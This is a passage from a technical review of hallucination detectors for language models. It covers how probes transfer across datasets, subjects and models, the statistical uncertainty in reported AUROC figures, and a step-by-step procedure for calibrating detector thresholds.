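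Transfer becomes less reliable as the new questions become less similar to the original ones. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, using four models to read the text. *When Answers Stray from Questions* and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, both from 2026, tested transfer between subjects.

- From RAGTruth to HaluEval, Rathmayr and colleagues' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so sharing a task was not enough.
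- From general questions to biomedical ones, *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) found that probes on the answer's hidden states lost much of their accuracy. A method that decomposes the answer's representation relative to the question's beat the best of them by more than 10 points in all four models.
- Between six subject areas, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors based on selected neurons fell from an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 across subjects.

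A probe can also fail on a new dataset because it was trained on too few labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes scored 0.46 and 0.47 on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.88 to 0.89 there after training on 15,090 labelled responses, and 0.73 to 0.80 in a cross-validation on 5,000 responses. Limiting the probes' capacity also mattered. With the default regularisation and all coordinates, the probes fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on new responses.

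### A different model

A new model can affect the detector by writing the text or by supplying the hidden states. *CHORD* reports a pilot study of the second case. Three trained detectors worked well when trained and tested on the same model (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B or Ministral3-8B), but fell to near chance when trained on one model's hidden states and applied to another's. The vectors had the same number of coordinates in all three models, but the models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the same coordinate to mean the same thing in each.

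Changing only the model that writes the answers does much less harm. Rathmayr and colleagues use one fixed model to read answers from any source. When they left one of the six writers out of the training data, the AUROC on that writer's answers changed by at most about 0.02. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) likewise found that a probe can judge answers from another model family, and that the size of the reading model matters more than whether it wrote the answer.

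The same model can give different hidden states if the software stores its numbers at a different precision. In Rathmayr and colleagues' project, accidental mismatches between training and use lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. A detector calibrated on a 16-bit model may need to be recalibrated if the deployed model is compressed to 4 bits.

### A threshold for one detector

Ding and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.810 for D2HScore with Llama-3.1-8B on the 900 English questions of Belebele. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers would also accept 53.52% of the wrong ones.

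As calculated earlier, the published rates imply 71 wrong answers and 829 correct ones. A multiple such as 142 wrong answers would also fit the rates, but the area under the precision-recall curve is evidence against this. For a score close to guessing, that area is about equal to the share of correct answers. The weakest baselines have areas of 92% to 93%, which matches 829/900 = 92%. With 142 wrong answers, the expected area would be about 84%.

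The threshold then divides the answers as follows:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 33 | 38 | 71 |
| Correct | 41 | 788 | 829 |
| Total | 74 | 826 | 900 |

The detector catches 46% of the wrong answers, and 45% of the answers it flags are wrong. It lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 7.9% to 4.6%. It blocks 33 errors but also 41 correct answers, so it is worth using if a missed error does at least 41/33 ≈ 1.24 times as much harm as a false flag.

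These figures come from a threshold set on the same 900 answers, few of which were wrong. The share of wrong answers that pass, 38 out of 71, has a standard error of √(0.535 × 0.465 / 71) ≈ 0.06, so the true rate on new data of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 65%.

The AUROC is uncertain for the same reason. One can compute it by finding, for each wrong answer, the share of correct answers that score higher, and averaging the 71 results. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, these shares have a standard deviation of about 0.21 at an AUROC of 0.81, and so do the corresponding shares for the correct answers. The standard error is then

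√(0.21²/71 + 0.21²/829) ≈ 0.026,

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.76 to 0.86. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 71 wrong answers. Collecting more correct ones would hardly reduce it.

### Thresholds and error rates

A threshold that works at one error rate may be unsuitable at another, even if the scores behave the same way. Suppose the model got 270 of the 900 Belebele questions wrong instead of 71. With the same catch rate and false-flag rate, the detector would catch about 125 errors and flag about 31 correct answers, so 80% of its flags would be right instead of 45%.

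Rathmayr and colleagues observed the reverse. Their best single probe flags an answer when the estimated probability of hallucination exceeds 0.5. They score it by F1, which is high only if the probe catches most hallucinations and most of its flags are right. F1 was 0.763 when 35% of the answers were hallucinated. It dropped to about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated in about 10% of their answers.

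Part of that drop occurs because F1 depends on the hallucination rate. A detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 15% of correct answers has an F1 of 0.77 when 35% of answers are hallucinated and 0.51 when 10% are. The rest of the drop suggests that the probe's scores also behaved somewhat differently on these two models' answers, where its AUROC (0.81 and 0.82) was lower than for the other four models.

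### A calibration procedure

These results lead to a procedure for setting up a detector in a new setting, whether it is a fixed formula or a probe.

1. **Collect labelled examples from the target setting.** Run the actual model on the kind of questions it will receive, with the prompt format, decoding settings and numerical precision it will have in use. Label its answers, and record refusals and unfinished responses separately so that they don't count as false statements. Then divide the examples into one part for choosing the polarity and layer, one for the threshold and one for the final check. All answers to the same question or source text belong in the same part. RAGTruth shows why, since it has answers from six models for each text, and a random split would put the same text in both training and test data.

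2. **Determine the polarity.** Compute the AUROC on the first part, separately for each subject or task, and reverse the score only if the result is clearly below 0.5. With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, a useless score has a standard error of about 0.06, so a result of 0.40 could easily be chance. *HalluScan* (2026) illustrates the risk. Three of its six detectors, which use only a model's outputs, tended to score correct answers as more suspect, so the study reversed them for all models and subjects. One of the three, semantic entropy, still scored 0.31 for one model on science questions. But 93% of the science answers were wrong, which left an average of three or four correct answers per model, too few to establish either direction. If polarity differs between types of error, no single threshold will catch them all, and a small classifier or a second score may be necessary.

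3. **Choose the layer.** Compare layers by cross-validation within the first part, and prefer a layer whose neighbours also do well. Picking the best of many results rewards luck. If 32 layers gave independent noise, the best of them in its better direction would average about 0.64 with 50 answers per class. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it doesn't vanish. For trained probes, averaging the predictions of several good layers avoids having to pick one. Lee and colleagues averaged five and reached 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer. The middle layer, chosen without any comparison, reached 0.941.

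4. **Set the threshold.** Use the second part, and choose the threshold from the cost of missed errors and false flags or from the share of correct answers that users can afford to lose. For D2HScore, this step also requires fixing the minimum and maximum for its normalisation. A threshold meant to flag 5% of correct answers is imprecise if it rests on few of them. With 100 correct answers, the share it flags in practice could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

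5. **Check the result on held-out examples.** Apply the fixed detector once to the third part. Report how many errors it catches and how many correct answers it flags, with confidence intervals, and compare it with perplexity and response length on the same answers. If it does no better than these, the internal signals aren't worth recording.

Labelling takes the most work, because hallucinations may be rare. At Belebele's error rate of 7.9%, measuring an AUROC of about 0.81 with a standard error of 0.03 requires about 670 labelled answers in the final part alone. Labelling more of the answers that seem likely to be wrong would reduce this number, but it would also artificially raise the sample's error rate, which the user would have to correct for when estimating how many flags are right.

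The direction and threshold need a new check after a change of model version, numerical precision, prompt format or subject, or after a clear change in the share of answers that the detector flags. Users can monitor this share continuously because measuring it requires no labels. It can rise because the model makes more errors or because the scores have shifted for another reason, and users can only tell which by labelling new answers.
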